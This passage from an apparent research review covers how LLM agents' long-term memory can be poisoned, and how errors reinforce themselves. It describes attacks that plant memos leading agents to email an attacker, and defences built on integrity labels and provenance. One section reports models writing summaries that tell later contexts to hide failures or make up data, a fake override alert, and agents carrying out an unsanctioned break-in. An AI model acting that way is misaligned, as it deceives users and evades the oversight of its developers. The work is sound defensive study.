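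The planted memory almost always came up when it was relevant, and the assistants mostly ignored it when it wasn't. Some assistants, including ChatGPT, put all of a user's memories into the context, so a planted memory can reach the model without being retrieved by a search. This advantage to the attacker is limited, because a false preference about drinks will still mostly affect conversations about drinks, while a rule that applies to every Python file has far more chances to do harm.

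For related requests, attacks succeeded from start to finish in 41% to 74% of conversations and 3% to 66% of tasks with tools. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 6.5% of the memories designed to affect its actions. Multiplying by its retrieval and usage rates gives:

$$0.065 \times 0.94 \times 0.60 \approx 0.04$$

Sonnet's protection came almost entirely from refusing to store the entry. Once the entry was stored, Sonnet would retrieve and use it in about 56% of related tasks (0.94 × 0.60). In a shared store, another agent may write the entry, and an agent that would have refused to store it then loses most of its protection.

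### Storing an instruction and acting on it

*Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) also measured storage and action separately, in 29 model versions from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The agent searched a set of company documents for compliance rules and saved what it found. One of the documents was a fake memo that required the agent to forward all outgoing email to an outside auditor, whose address belonged to the attacker. After two unrelated sessions, the user asked the agent to draft a project update.

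Seven of the 29 versions emailed the attacker in at least nine of ten runs, and eleven more did so in some runs. Newer versions were not always safer. GPT-5 emailed the attacker in one of ten runs, and its successor, GPT-5.1, did so in all ten.

A planted entry can look harmless in a test that gives the agent no reason to use it. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 saved the attacker's address in 40, 33 and 31 of 40 runs and never emailed it. But they sent almost no email to anyone, because the user had asked only for a draft and had supplied no news to put in it. When Leong supplied the news and asked the agent to send the message, the three models copied in the attacker in 20, 5 and 6 of 20 runs.

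The wording of the stored entry also seemed to matter. In 17 of the follow-up runs with GPT-5.6-sol and Haiku, the memory held a plain instruction to forward email, and the agent emailed the attacker in 11 of them. In the other 23 runs, the memory held a warning, a note to verify the rule first, or no mention of the address, and the agent never emailed the attacker. The numbers are small and Leong did not assign the wordings at random, but the results suggest that a later rewrite that drops "verify this first" could make a harmless entry dangerous. Counting calls to the save tool can also mislead, because GPT-5.6-luna called it in all ten of its runs and never stored the attacker's address.

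Blocking access to the entry doesn't always stop the attack if the agent can still reach the original document. Before the last session of another test, Leong removed the tool for recalling memories. In 74 of 99 runs, GPT-5.1 searched the company documents again, found the memo and emailed the attacker. A fault in the save tool affected those runs, so the rate is approximate.

Leong's setup made exposure easy because two of the three files in the document collection were malicious and the user had asked the agent to save any rules it found. A working store holds more entries, so the agent is less likely to retrieve a planted one.

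### Competition from legitimate entries

Two experiments seem to disagree about how much this competition helps. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* tested MINJA's patient-swapping attack on a hospital agent running on GPT-4o-mini. The attack succeeded in 62% of trials when the store started empty, but in only about 6% when it started with six legitimate records, two of them about the targeted patient.

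In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) found that a few planted entries could make up nearly half of what an agent retrieved. They gave a data-analysis agent a store with 100 legitimate records of past work and 10 planted ones that recommended unsafe shortcuts. Over 12 ordinary requests, the agent retrieved 48 entries, of which 23 (48%) were planted.

Both results can hold because the size of the store matters less than the number of entries that compete for a particular request. Suppose the memory system returns the $k$ entries most similar to a request $q$. Leaving ties aside, it returns a planted entry $p$ only if fewer than $k$ other entries $m$ are more similar:

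$$\#\{m : \text{sim}(q,m) > \text{sim}(q,p)\} < k$$

The hospital agent retrieved the three records most similar to the question, measuring similarity by the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. The planted records named two patients, while the question and the legitimate records about its patient named only one. Two legitimate records on the right subject could therefore take two of the three places. When the agent retrieved ten records, the attack's success rate rose again to 38%.

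In MemoryGraft, the 100 legitimate records covered many kinds of work, so few were relevant to any one request. Srivastava and He worded the planted records as answers to common questions, such as how to check a data file quickly, and labelled them "validated" and "safe". The agent combined the top three results of a keyword search with the top three of a search by meaning, so a planted record had to rank in the top three of only one search. The 48% figure measures retrieval, not how often the agent took the unsafe shortcuts. The researchers also wrote the 12 test requests themselves.

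Dilution is easiest to calculate when the system picks entries at random. Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, analyses a defence that draws $k$ entries from the $m$ best search results. If $t$ of those results are planted, the chance of drawing at least one is:

$$1 - \frac{\binom{m-t}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}$$

If a store contains one planted entry, a random draw of $k$ entries from $m$ candidates includes it with probability $k/m$. Drawing five entries gives a 45% chance with 11 candidates and 25% with 20. Sharma's defence repeats the draw five times and takes the majority answer, and attacks succeeded in 37.8% of trials with the smaller store and 8.0% with the larger one. Ordinary search doesn't select entries at random, so an attacker can word an entry to make its retrieval more likely. In MemoryGraft, 48% of the retrieved entries were planted, whereas random selection would have given about 9%.

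A well-prepared attack can keep working in a much larger store. Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, refined their planted text on local copies of memory systems before using it. When they increased the legitimate entries from 100 to 3,000, retrieval of the planted entry fell from 99% to 77% in the worst case. The attack still succeeded from start to finish in 59% to 69% of cases. As with the hospital agent, retrieving more entries at a time made the attack more effective.

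Legitimate entries therefore protect the subjects they cover well. The online shop's memory store might hold thousands of entries about payment code but only one about where to download a new library. If an attacker planted that one, no legitimate entry competes with it when an agent sets up a new machine. Competition doesn't help with a file like CLAUDE.md, because the agent loads the whole file.

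## Drift and errors that reinforce themselves

Legitimate entries that compete with a planted one help only if they are true. Agents write most of these entries and sometimes make mistakes, so a store can fill with false entries even without an attacker. How bad this gets depends on whether later sessions correct the mistakes or copy them.

### Agents copy the work they retrieve

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three agents that save finished tasks and retrieve similar ones as examples. One wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, one predicted the path a car should take, and one identified attacks on networked devices. The more closely a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. The researchers call this *experience following*. Some of the resemblance is harmless,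 since similar tasks often have similar right answers, but an agent that closely follows its stored examples will also repeat their errors.

The researchers then changed the rule for what each agent saved. The agents started with 100 or 180 records and worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks. Under the strictest rule, an agent saved its work only if it agreed well enough with the known correct answer. This check stood in for a careful human reviewer. The table shows the percentage of tasks that succeeded.

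| What the agent saved | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 17 | 41 | 60 |
| Everything | 13 | 32 | 60 |
| Work that a language model approved | 31 | 37 | 61 |
| Work that passed the strict check | 39 | 51 | 63 |

Two of the agents did worse when they saved everything than when they saved nothing. Having a language model approve what was saved helped the hospital records agent a lot, but the driving agent still did worse than it had with only its starting store.

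To test whether errors in the stored work were to blame, Xiong and colleagues had the driving agent retrieve the same examples with correct outputs in place of the stored ones. Performance improved at once. The gap between the two versions kept widening when the agent saved everything or relied on the language model's approval, as one would expect if each error led to more. Most of these experiments used GPT-4o-mini, which is now an old and weak model.

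Newer models can still follow a bad memory. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026) gives one illustrative case, in which an agent's memory had linked the word "Tuesday" with doubling a number. On a new arithmetic problem that mentioned Tuesday, the agent worked out the correct answer, 61, but still gave 122. In a small controlled test, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, had an agent attempt 30 tasks in simulated everyday apps. It succeeded in 23% without stored skills, 40% with useful skills, and 20% with skills that contained a wrong rule. The agent completed only about one fewer task with wrong skills than with none, so the harm in this test was mainly the lost benefit of good skills.

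An error can also outlive the entry that introduced it. A stored rule leads an agent to take a wrong step, the task record includes that step, and a later session derives a new rule from the record. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou call this *error reproduction*. They labelled a rule as suspect if tasks that retrieved it had a success rate at least five percentage points lower than tasks that did not. In most of the six settings, rules with a suspect ancestor were more likely to be suspect than rules without one, by as much as 55 percentage points. This doesn't prove that the error was inherited, because a rule and its ancestor may both concern harder tasks.

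They also compared agents that stored the guidance they derived with agents that used it once and discarded it, keeping only the raw records of their work. Discarding it raised success in all four settings. With Llama-4-Scout, success rose from 27% to 55% on household tasks in a text-based simulator and from 34% to 46% on simulated online shopping. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, the gains were smaller, from 93% to 96% and from 47% to 54%. Some of the harm from storing guidance probably came from agents reusing bad rules directly, so these figures don't measure error reproduction alone. But because errors can reproduce, deleting a bad rule is not enough if entries derived from it remain.

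### What repeated rewriting does to a store

Many memory systems have a model rewrite the store as new material arrives. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a sudden failure of this method, called *context collapse*. An agent working on the same simulated apps rewrote its whole memory after every task. After 60 steps the memory held 18,282 tokens (word fragments), and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model compressed the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved with no memory. This was one run of one memory system, so it shows that collapse can happen but not how often.

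Gradual damage to memory seems to be common. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) picked 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. The puzzles came from ARC-AGI, a test in which the solver infers a rule from example grids. The model then wrote lessons from the correct solutions to those puzzles, updating its memory after each one. After ten rounds, it solved only 52.6% of the puzzles.

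A model may fail a puzzle it has solved before, so accuracy on puzzles chosen because the model had solved them would probably decline somewhat anyway. But when GPT-5.4 wrote its lessons from all 19 solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle, even after 50 rounds, so the problem lay in the repeated small updates. In a larger test with 33 puzzles and ten runs, average accuracy fell from 55.1% after the first pass through the material to 38.5% after the tenth.

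Zhang, Lin and colleagues give three reasons why the lessons get worse. The model merges lessons from different types of problem. It drops the conditions under which a lesson applies, as it did with the online shop's warning about refund tests. And when it is given many near-identical problems, it writes lessons that fit only those. In another experiment, they restricted what GPT-5.4 could do when it updated its memory and measured its accuracy on puzzles.

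| How the agent updated its memory | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Rewrote existing lessons | 43.2 |
| Only added lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0 |
| Added and deleted lessons, but never rewrote them | 64.0 |
| Only added lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0 |
| Kept the raw records and wrote no lessons | 76.6 |

The researchers call rewriting the most damaging single step. Yet an agent that stopped rewriting and only added lessons gained just 7 points when it could see the old ones, and another 20 when they were hidden. This suggests that old lessons mislead the model as it writes new ones, which is how an error would reinforce itself.

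More capable models don't avoid the problem entirely. When four recent models managed their own memory through a coding agent, each model's accuracy rose at first and then fell. The table gives the percentages.

| Model | No memory | Peak | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

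Scores vary from one test to the next, so measuring the decline from the highest score exaggerates it. Comparing the last column with the first is safer. By that measure, memory still helped Claude Sonnet 5, made no difference to GLM 5.2 and harmed the other two models.

Summaries also tend to lose restrictions. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test in which compaction kept only 17% of users' constraints on average. It also cites a study in which, for 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model, rewriting kept a claim but dropped the limits its source had placed on its use. A manager's "you may issue refunds for this order" could become "agents may issue refunds". But a claim that was already wrong in the old memory may well persist through each rewrite, a tendency *KEEPER* (2026) calls "self-consistency bias".

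Keeping every raw record unchanged also causes problems, because the store grows without limit and some records go out of date. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that when facts reversed over time, append-only stores did worse than no memory, while revoking contradicted entries kept accuracy up. So an agent has to remove outdated claims without repeatedly paraphrasing the ones that still hold.

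### When success and use pass for evidence

Dash and colleagues found that some agents treat a step as validated if it ran without an error. This is weak evidence that the step was correct, because a database query can run without an error and return a plausible table that answers the wrong question.

Agents often repeat their mistakes when they grade their own work. In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) had models answer factual questions and judge the answers before saving them. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved 31% of its own wrong answers, GPT-5.4 approved 41%, and GPT-5.4-mini approved 54%. In a separate test on database queries, the agent approved 90% of its correct queries but also 76% of its wrong ones, so its approval gave a later session very little evidence that a query was correct.

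Having a stronger model regrade the saved answers helped only a little. On a scale where 0 means no relation to the truth and 1 means a perfect match, the original self-grades scored 0.22. Adjusting them with GPT-5.4's grades raised this to 0.32, while adjusting them with a check against retrieved documents raised it to 0.81. GPT-5.4 tended to misgrade the same answers that Claude Haiku had overrated, whereas the documents supplied evidence that did not depend on a model's output.

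Failures can mislead an agent as well. *Honest Lying* (2026) examined agents that learn only whether a task passed or failed and then write an explanation of what went wrong. The explanation may be false, but the agent stores it and acts on it in later attempts. In one of the systems studied, a false rule became entrenched once it had two votes of agreement, and the agent then applied it in every test environment. False rules about what to avoid are especially hard to correct, because an agent that concludes a method never works stops trying it and so never sees it succeed.

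Frequent use can also make an entry look reliable. Many stores must delete records to stay manageable, and a simple rule is to keep whatever agents retrieve often. Xiong and colleagues tested a rule that deleted records agents had rarely retrieved recently. With the strict rule for saving work in place, it cut the hospital agent's store from 1,012 records to 302 without reducing accuracy. Retrieval counts are a reasonable guide to which records an agent can do without, but they don't show which records are true, because agents retrieve entries that are similar to the task, whether or not they are correct. Such a rule will keep a false entry about a common task and may delete a true one about a rare emergency. GitHub Copilot's memory also renews entries after use.

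Some systems do take results into account, but still reward use for its own sake. One of the methods that Wang, Panaganti and Zhou tested for comparison, their version of a system called AutoRefine, gave each stored skill a score. Leaving out a tiny correction term, the score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{successes}}{\text{uses}} \times \log(1 + \text{uses})$$

A skill that agents used 100 times, with 50 successes, scores $0.5 \times \log 101 \approx 2.3$, which ranks it above a skill that succeeded in all three of its uses and scores $1 \times \log 4 \approx 1.4$. It is reasonable to give less weight to a skill with only three uses, but the score keeps rising with use even if the success rate never improves. A skill counts as used if it was merely in the agent's context, and it gets credit for every success that follows. The online shop's useless advice to clear the cache would score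 highly, with an 80% success rate and many uses.

Researchers have rarely measured the effect of use separately from that of a wrong grade. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) adapts tests from human psychology to examine a related question, whether a memory system can distinguish evidence for a claim from a mere mention of it.

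### A simple model of how errors build up

All of these mechanisms make a new entry more likely to be false if the store already contains false ones. A simple model, offered only as an illustration, shows why this matters. Let $f$ be the share of the store that is false. Suppose a new entry is false with probability

$$e + kf$$

Here $e$ is the rate of fresh mistakes, and $k$ measures how readily false entries lead to more. If $k$ is zero, agents never pass on an error. If $k$ is 0.8, a store that is 10% false adds 8 percentage points to the chance that the next entry is false.

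The share stops changing when new entries are false exactly as often as old ones, so that $f = e + kf$. Solving for $f$ gives

$$f^* = \frac{e}{1-k}$$

With $e = 2\%$ and $k = 0.8$, the store settles at 10% false, five times the rate of fresh mistakes.

Now add a check that stops half of all false entries, and assume that a true entry takes the place of each one it stops. A new entry is then false with probability $\frac{1}{2}(e + kf)$, and the store settles at

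$$f^* = \frac{e/2}{1-k/2} = \frac{0.01}{0.6} \approx 1.7\%$$

Here, a check that catches half of the errors cuts their share by a factor of six, because it halves both the fresh mistakes and the number of new errors that each old one produces. The table shows how the result changes with $k$ when $e$ stays at 2%.

| $k$ | False share without the check | False share with the check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 1.0% |
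| 0.5 | 4% | 1.3% |
| 0.8 | 10% | 1.7% |
| 0.9 | 20% | 1.8% |
| 0.95 | 40% | 1.9% |
| 0.98 | 100% | 2.0% |

As $k$ approaches 1, small changes in it have large effects. Raising $k$ from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the share of memory that is false, and at 0.98 the memory eventually contains nothing true. With the check in place, the same changes have little effect, provided the check catches copied errors as often as new ones. A checker that is a copy of the model that made the errors may miss the ones that spread most easily.

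The damage can take a long time to appear. Suppose a store starts with 1,000 true entries, never deletes anything, and has $e = 2\%$ and $k = 0.8$. The gap between the current share of false entries and its final level shrinks in proportion to $n^{-(1-k)}$, where $n$ is the number of entries, so the store has to grow 32-fold to get halfway. At about 32,000 entries, 5% would be false and the share would still be rising. A store of fixed size that replaces old entries at random gets halfway after replacing its contents about three and a half times. A clean audit in the first few months is therefore weak evidence that $k$ is low.

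Asadolahi and colleagues tested a more detailed version of this model on an agent that answered 1,534 questions by writing database queries. The agent graded each query, saved it with the grade, and retrieved the four most similar cases for each new question. It got 32% of queries wrong when none of the retrieved cases was wrongly approved, and 61% when all of them were. A line fitted to the results had a slope of 0.38, which corresponds to $k$. From these figures and the agent's lenient grading, the model predicted that 45% of approved entries would be wrong. The actual share was 42%. The researchers calculated that it would have been 28% without feedback from the store.

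The close match is less convincing than it looks. The 28% figure assumes that without feedback the agent would make mistakes at the rate it showed when all the retrieved cases were clean. Those questions may simply have been easier, although the slope was similar within each of three difficulty levels. An otherwise identical agent with no memory got 47.6% of the queries wrong. Applying the same lenient grading to that error rate gives

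$$\frac{0.476 \times 0.76}{0.476 \times 0.76 + 0.524 \times 0.90} \approx 0.43$$

So 43% of approved entries would be wrong without any feedback, which is as close to the observed figure as the model's prediction. An experiment in the same study gives better evidence that the wrong entries did harm. When the researchers lowered the grades of suspicious entries, such as queries that crashed or returned nothing, accuracy rose from 54.0% to 56.9%. The harm was modest, and even the uncorrected memory was slightly better than no memory, which gave 52.4% accuracy.

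### Circular citation on Wikipedia

An error on Wikipedia can reinforce itself when someone adds a false claim, a newspaper copies it without credit, and an editor then cites the newspaper as the source. The cartoonist Randall Munroe named this "citogenesis" in 2011.

In February 2009, just before Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg became Germany's economics minister, an anonymous user added "Wilhelm" to the long list of his first names on German Wikipedia. Several newspapers and news sites printed the extra name. When some Wikipedia editors asked for evidence, others cited Spiegel Online, a news site that had repeated the error. The user revealed the prank a few days later on BILDblog, a site that monitors the German press.

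In 2008 an American student, Dylan Breves, added a joke to the Wikipedia article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, saying that it was also called the "Brazilian aardvark". By the time Eric Randall told the story in *The New Yorker* in 2014, the name had appeared in British newspapers and a book from a university press, and the Wikipedia article cited a newspaper for it.

Wikipedia's rule that claims need a published source usually helps editors catch inventions. In these cases it helped inventions survive, because editors could see that a source existed but not where its information came from. The number of sources was misleading in the same way as the shop's eight records of clearing the cache.

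Agents can complete such a loop much faster. One agent saves a guess about why customers are leaving, a second uses it in a report, and a third reads the report and saves the claim again, this time citing a company document. The new entry looks better supported than the original guess. To notice the problem, a reader would have to trace the report back to the original guess in shared memory, which is possible only if the system recorded what the second agent read.

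### Harmful notes that agents write for later contexts

The errors described so far began as honest mistakes or human pranks, but agents have also written notes that steered later work in ways nobody had asked for. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published six reports on unexpected behaviour in its models, two of them about compaction summaries. The newsletter article *OpenAI's models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026) describes both. The models wrote these summaries during reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score.

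In one training run of an unreleased model from the Astra family, OpenAI found 27 summaries with instructions that resembled attempts to override the model's rules. One contained a fake "BREACH ALERT" telling the next context to ignore developer messages. The model recognised it as suspicious and continued the task. Another summary, from a literature review, added a rule that the answer must be under 30 words, with no tools and no citations. The model obeyed and returned a 23-word refusal, which the grader marked incorrect.

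These notes were rare, and none of the instructions reappeared when OpenAI had the model write the full summaries again. The company suspects that the model had trouble ending its summaries, and has fixed a related fault, but it hasn't shown that this was the cause. OpenAI's general monitor found no such instructions in the training run for the released Astra model.

The other report describes behaviour that was more frequent and easier to explain. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, some summaries included instructions for the next context to hide a problem. One agent couldn't find the historical data it needed for a financial model, so it proposed in its summary to make up reasonable values and not mention this unless the user asked. Another agent had used versions of its sources that didn't match the labels it was recording, and it wrote in its summary not to disclose the mismatch. According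 to Popular AI, later contexts often followed these instructions. OpenAI's explanation is that hiding a failure can earn a higher score in training, and an instruction to keep hiding it preserves that advantage after the context is reset.

OpenAI flagged 2.15% of the summaries in GPT-5.6 Sol's training for this behaviour, and 0.27% in the training of its successor, GPT-6 Astra, after improvements to alignment. These rates come from particular training runs, and deployed agents may write such notes more or less often. At the lower rate, a company whose agents write 2,000 summaries a day would still get about five a day that contain an instruction to conceal something.

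If a system saves such summaries to a shared store, other people's sessions can read the instructions too. Agents can also create shared stores that nobody planned. In July 2026, OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI agents on a German software developers' wiki, where people had made only about 20 edits in the previous decade. A company's rules for its own store would not have covered that wiki.

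## Who may write what: permissions and records of origin

The simplest way to keep bad entries out of a shared store is to limit who can write to it. A team can give each agent a private area for notes, let it write to its project's shared area, and block it from changing the organisation's other entries. In the online shop, an agent that fixes payment code could then add notes about payments but couldn't change the site deployment instructions that every agent uses. If an attacker tricks that agent into writing a false entry, the entry stays within the payment project.

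### Private and shared tiers

Rezazadeh and colleagues' Collaborative Memory system separates shared entries from private ones, which only the user they came from can see. Two graphs hold the permissions, and both can change over time. One links each user to the agents they may call, and the other links each agent to the resources it may use, such as a database or a search tool. Every entry carries a permanent record of when it was created, for which user, by which agents and from which resources.

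An agent $a$ working for user $u$ at time $t$ may read an entry $m$ only if

$$\mathcal{A}(m) \subseteq \mathcal{A}(u,t) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathcal{R}(m) \subseteq \mathcal{R}(a,t)$$

Under the first condition, the user must have permission to call every agent that contributed to the entry. Under the second, the reading agent must have permission to use every resource used to produce it. If one of the shop's agents wrote an entry using the payroll database, a colleague's agent without access to payroll can't read that entry, even in the shared tier. If that agent later gains access, it can read the entry without anyone having to move it.

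This rule protects secrets better than it protects accuracy. Few agents can use the payroll database, but nearly all can search the web, so an entry copied from a stranger's web page meets the second condition for nearly every agent. Entries from the least reliable sources can therefore reach the most agents. Collaborative Memory's separate write policies for the two tiers can also redact or block content, but a team would have to add its own rule about untrustworthy sources.

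*Governed Memory* (Taheri, 2026) describes a commercial system that keeps each organisation's entries apart and can limit a search to one customer's records. In the company's own test, 500 queries designed to extract another customer's data all failed. The system stores typed properties alongside free-text facts. For example, the value of a deal has to be a number, which prevents an attacker from hiding an instruction there, although the number can still be wrong.

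Permissions work only if every route into the store enforces them. Margalit and colleagues tested their own live service, MemClaw, which gives agents trust levels from 0 (read only) to 3 (write to other groups' entries). An agent at level 1 should not have been able to read another group's entries, but it could fetch one by its ID because the fetch code checked only the agent's company. The operators fixed the fault the next day, and 36 repeat attempts failed.

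Write rules can also keep out corrections. MemClaw rejected new entries that closely resembled existing ones, and in a test with pairs of contradictory facts it rejected 206 of 400. "The service runs in region A" and "The service runs in region B" are nearly the same text, so a duplicate filter can reject a correction as a repeat. The test also generated many exact repeats, and Margalit and colleagues couldn't separate the two causes. When MemClaw accepted both entries, it marked the older one as outdated in all 90 cases.

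### Letting agents write facts but not rules

A team can also restrict what kind of entry an agent may write. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) proposes this as part of a defence against malicious text that spreads between agents through their files. Under this scheme, only an administrator can change the files that define an agent's identity and core rules, for example through a signed update. The agent can write notes for its current task, but its permission to do so expires.

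Long-term memory has two parts. Everything that an agent, a tool or a summariser writes goes into a candidate store, which no session loads automatically. A program outside the model then moves a candidate $c$ into trusted memory only if it passes five tests:

$$\text{Schema}(c) \land \text{SourceAllowed}(c) \land \text{ScopeAllowed}(c) \land \text{Auth}(c) \le A_{\max} \land \text{TTL}(c) \le T_{\max}$$

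The model can propose a memory entry but can't approve it. A proposed entry must fit a fixed format, come from a permitted source and apply only where it is allowed to. Its authority and lifetime must stay below set limits. The program rejects commands, tool permissions and free-form instructions to future sessions because the format has no place for them.

In the shop, "The refund tests delete records" could pass as a fact, while "Always install the library from this server" would fail. But a fact can still direct what agents do, as a rule would. If the format has a field for server addresses, an attacker can supply a false address, and the next agent that sets up a machine will use it. Only the test of the source could stop that entry. The restriction also prevents agents from passing on useful procedures by themselves.

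Zha and Wang report that their defence blocked every attack they had demonstrated on one agent framework without disrupting ordinary work. They published no counts of attempts or measurements of delay, so the result shows that the design can work but not how reliably.

### Integrity labels

A rule about permitted sources is hard to apply when an agent has read several of them. Kenneth Biba, a researcher at MITRE in the US, addressed a similar problem for military computers in a 1977 report. His model gives every file and every running program an integrity label on an ordered scale. In the strict version, a program can't read anything with a lower label than its own or write to anything with a higher one. In a looser version, the low-water-mark policy, a program may read anything, but its label drops to that of the least trusted thing it has read.

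The looser version suits agents better, since much of their work consists of reading emails and web pages. It takes three steps:

1. The system labels each source by the channel it came through, such as a reviewed file or the open web.
2. Each time a session reads something, the system lowers the session's label if the new material has a lower one.
3. When the session writes an entry, the entry's label can be no higher than the session's.

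In symbols, with higher numbers for more trusted material,

$$L(\text{session}) = \min_{x \,\in\, \text{read}} L(x), \qquad L(\text{entry}) \le L(\text{session})$$

Suppose the shop labels reviewed files 2, agents' notes from internal material 1, and anything from outside 0. An agent opens the team's reviewed guide to the payment system, so its session has a label of 2. It then looks up an error message on an unknown web page, and the label falls to $\min(2, 0) = 0$. If the agent then proposes the entry "The payment provider's test server resets every night", the entry's label can be at most 0.

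The entry gets this label even if the agent copied it word for word from the reviewed guide. The page might have influenced what the agent chose to save or how it worded it, and the system can't inspect the model to rule this out. If the agent had saved the entry before opening the page, the entry could have kept a label of 2. To keep web pages from affecting the labels on its notes, a team can have one session read internal files and write the notes while a separate session searches the web.

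A label records where material came from, not whether it is true. Karunanidhi (2026) makes this point in *Utility Under Attack* about Aegis, a memory system that trusts what the user types and distrusts web content, tool output and other agents' entries. Such a system can trust a user's mistake or distrust an accurate web page. Labelling by channel has the advantage that the system can assign a label without first determining whether the material is true.

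The label also has to survive rewriting. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, applies Biba's principle to agent memory and describes three ways in which untrusted material can come to look trustworthy:

- The agent summarises a web page in its own words, and the result looks like the agent's own note.
- A trusted tool returns text that an attacker supplied.
- An attacker plants the same claim in several places, so that the copies seem to confirm one another.

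In Louck's system, a summary of a source with a low trust label inherits that label, a tool's output inherits the lowest label among its inputs, and repeating an untrusted claim doesn't make it more trusted. An untrusted entry can still help to answer a question, but it can't by itself justify a payment, a change of settings or the release of data.

Louck compared this design with other types of defence on eight models. Attacks that disguised the source succeeded in up to 68% of cases against the other defences and never against Louck's. The result depends on the system having labelled each source correctly. The tests covered only a single agent's memory, not stores shared by several agents, where another group's agent may have assigned the label.

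### Why labels sink and entries need endorsement

Under the low-water-mark rule, labels can fall but never rise. Suppose that one session in ten reads something from outside and that every session also loads five random entries from the store. If a share $u$ of the store is untrusted, a new entry is untrusted with probability

$$1 - 0.9\,(1-u)^5$$

If the store starts fully trusted, 10% of the first batch of new entries would be untrusted. If each batch replaces the one before, the share rises to 47% in the second batch, 96% in the third and almost 100% in the fourth. Real sessions don't pick entries at random, but the example shows how quickly a little outside reading can give nearly every entry the lowest label. The labels then no longer help anyone tell good entries from bad.

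*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) measured how many of 13 scripted tasks an agent could complete under two rules for blocking sensitive actions. The tasks mixed trusted and untrusted material. In one, the agent had to pay a bill from a trusted record while its context also contained a note of unknown origin. The first rule blocked sensitive actions whenever the context contained anything untrusted, and the agent completed none of the tasks. The second rule checked each detail of an action separately, so the agent could make the payment if the recipient and the amount came from the trusted bill. The agent completed nine tasks under this rule, which still blocked every value the attacker had supplied.

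Ignoring entries with low labels can do just as much harm. Karunanidhi added plainly worded false statements to a standard test of conversational memory, and accuracy fell from 85% to 30%. Aegis ranks search results partly by label, but at its normal setting this made no measurable difference. With more weight on the label, accuracy rose from 32% to 70% in a collection where most of the untrusted material was harmless. In another collection, where the evidence for the right answers came from untrusted sources, the system retrieved none of that evidence for any of 120 questions, and accuracy was 4%.

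So some process, called endorsement, has to raise the labels of entries that deserve it. The endorser might be a person who reads the entry or a program that tests it against the code. Governed collaborative memory designs treat endorsement as the step from private to shared knowledge. According to *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an organisation has to decide who may take that step, what evidence they need, and how they record disagreement. Access control alone doesn't settle these questions.

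Biba's rule also limits who can endorse an entry. An agent that reads an untrusted entry to judge it becomes untrusted itself, so its approval can't raise the entry's label. Zha and Wang therefore require something outside the model to clear a session or an entry. Louck lets an agent use an untrusted value in a consequential action only if two independent trusted parties, such as a company register and a bank, confirm the value, or if the user approves that specific action.

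### What a record of origin should contain

An endorser needs to know what an entry is based on. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) lists seven things a system should record with each entry. The table applies them to the shop's warning about refund tests.

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Type of source | Test code and the output of one test run |
| Time | 3 March, 14:20 |
| Writer | The payment team's coding agent |
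| Supporting evidence | The refund test file and the saved output |
| How the agent used the evidence | Inferred from the code, then confirmed by the run |
| Confidence | High |
| Later changes | Shortened on 9 April by an agent tidying the store |

The last row would let a reader find the original wording and see that the short version omitted the exception for refunds. The survey also recommends marking each entry as a raw observation, an extracted fact, an inference or a revision, so that a reader could distinguish what an agent saw from what it concluded.

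Storing records of origin is relatively easy. Margalit and colleagues wrote 50 chains of four entries to MemClaw, each entry based on the one before, and later rebuilt every chain with the correct writer for each entry. Each step typically took about 0.3 seconds. But their test program supplied the links between entries, so the result doesn't show that agents would report their sources correctly.

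A digital signature proves which agent wrote an entry and that nobody has changed it since, but a legitimate agent may have written it after reading a malicious page. Ouyang and Hou tested signatures and their own system, MemLineage, against three scripted types of attack. Signatures stopped only the attack in which an unregistered writer planted the entry. MemLineage, which also records which earlier entries went into each new one, stopped all three.

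In a smaller test with live models, an agent summarised an untrusted document in one session and used the summary in another. Without a defence, GPT-5.3-codex carried out the attacker's action in 5 of 20 trials and GPT-5.4-mini in 2 of 10. With MemLineage, neither model did so in any trial. MemLineage's checks added less than a millisecond to each operation.

### Where records of origin fail

A summary can blend several sources in one sentence. *LMLineage* (2026) presents a tool that estimates each sentence's origins. In one recorded session, the tool traced a sentence 72% to the user's prompt and 28% to the model. These figures help spot mixed entries, but they don't show which part of the meaning came from which source. If a user writes "use the staging server for this test" and the agent saves "always use the staging server", most of the saved sentence comes from the user, but the model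 added the word "always", which makes it wrong.

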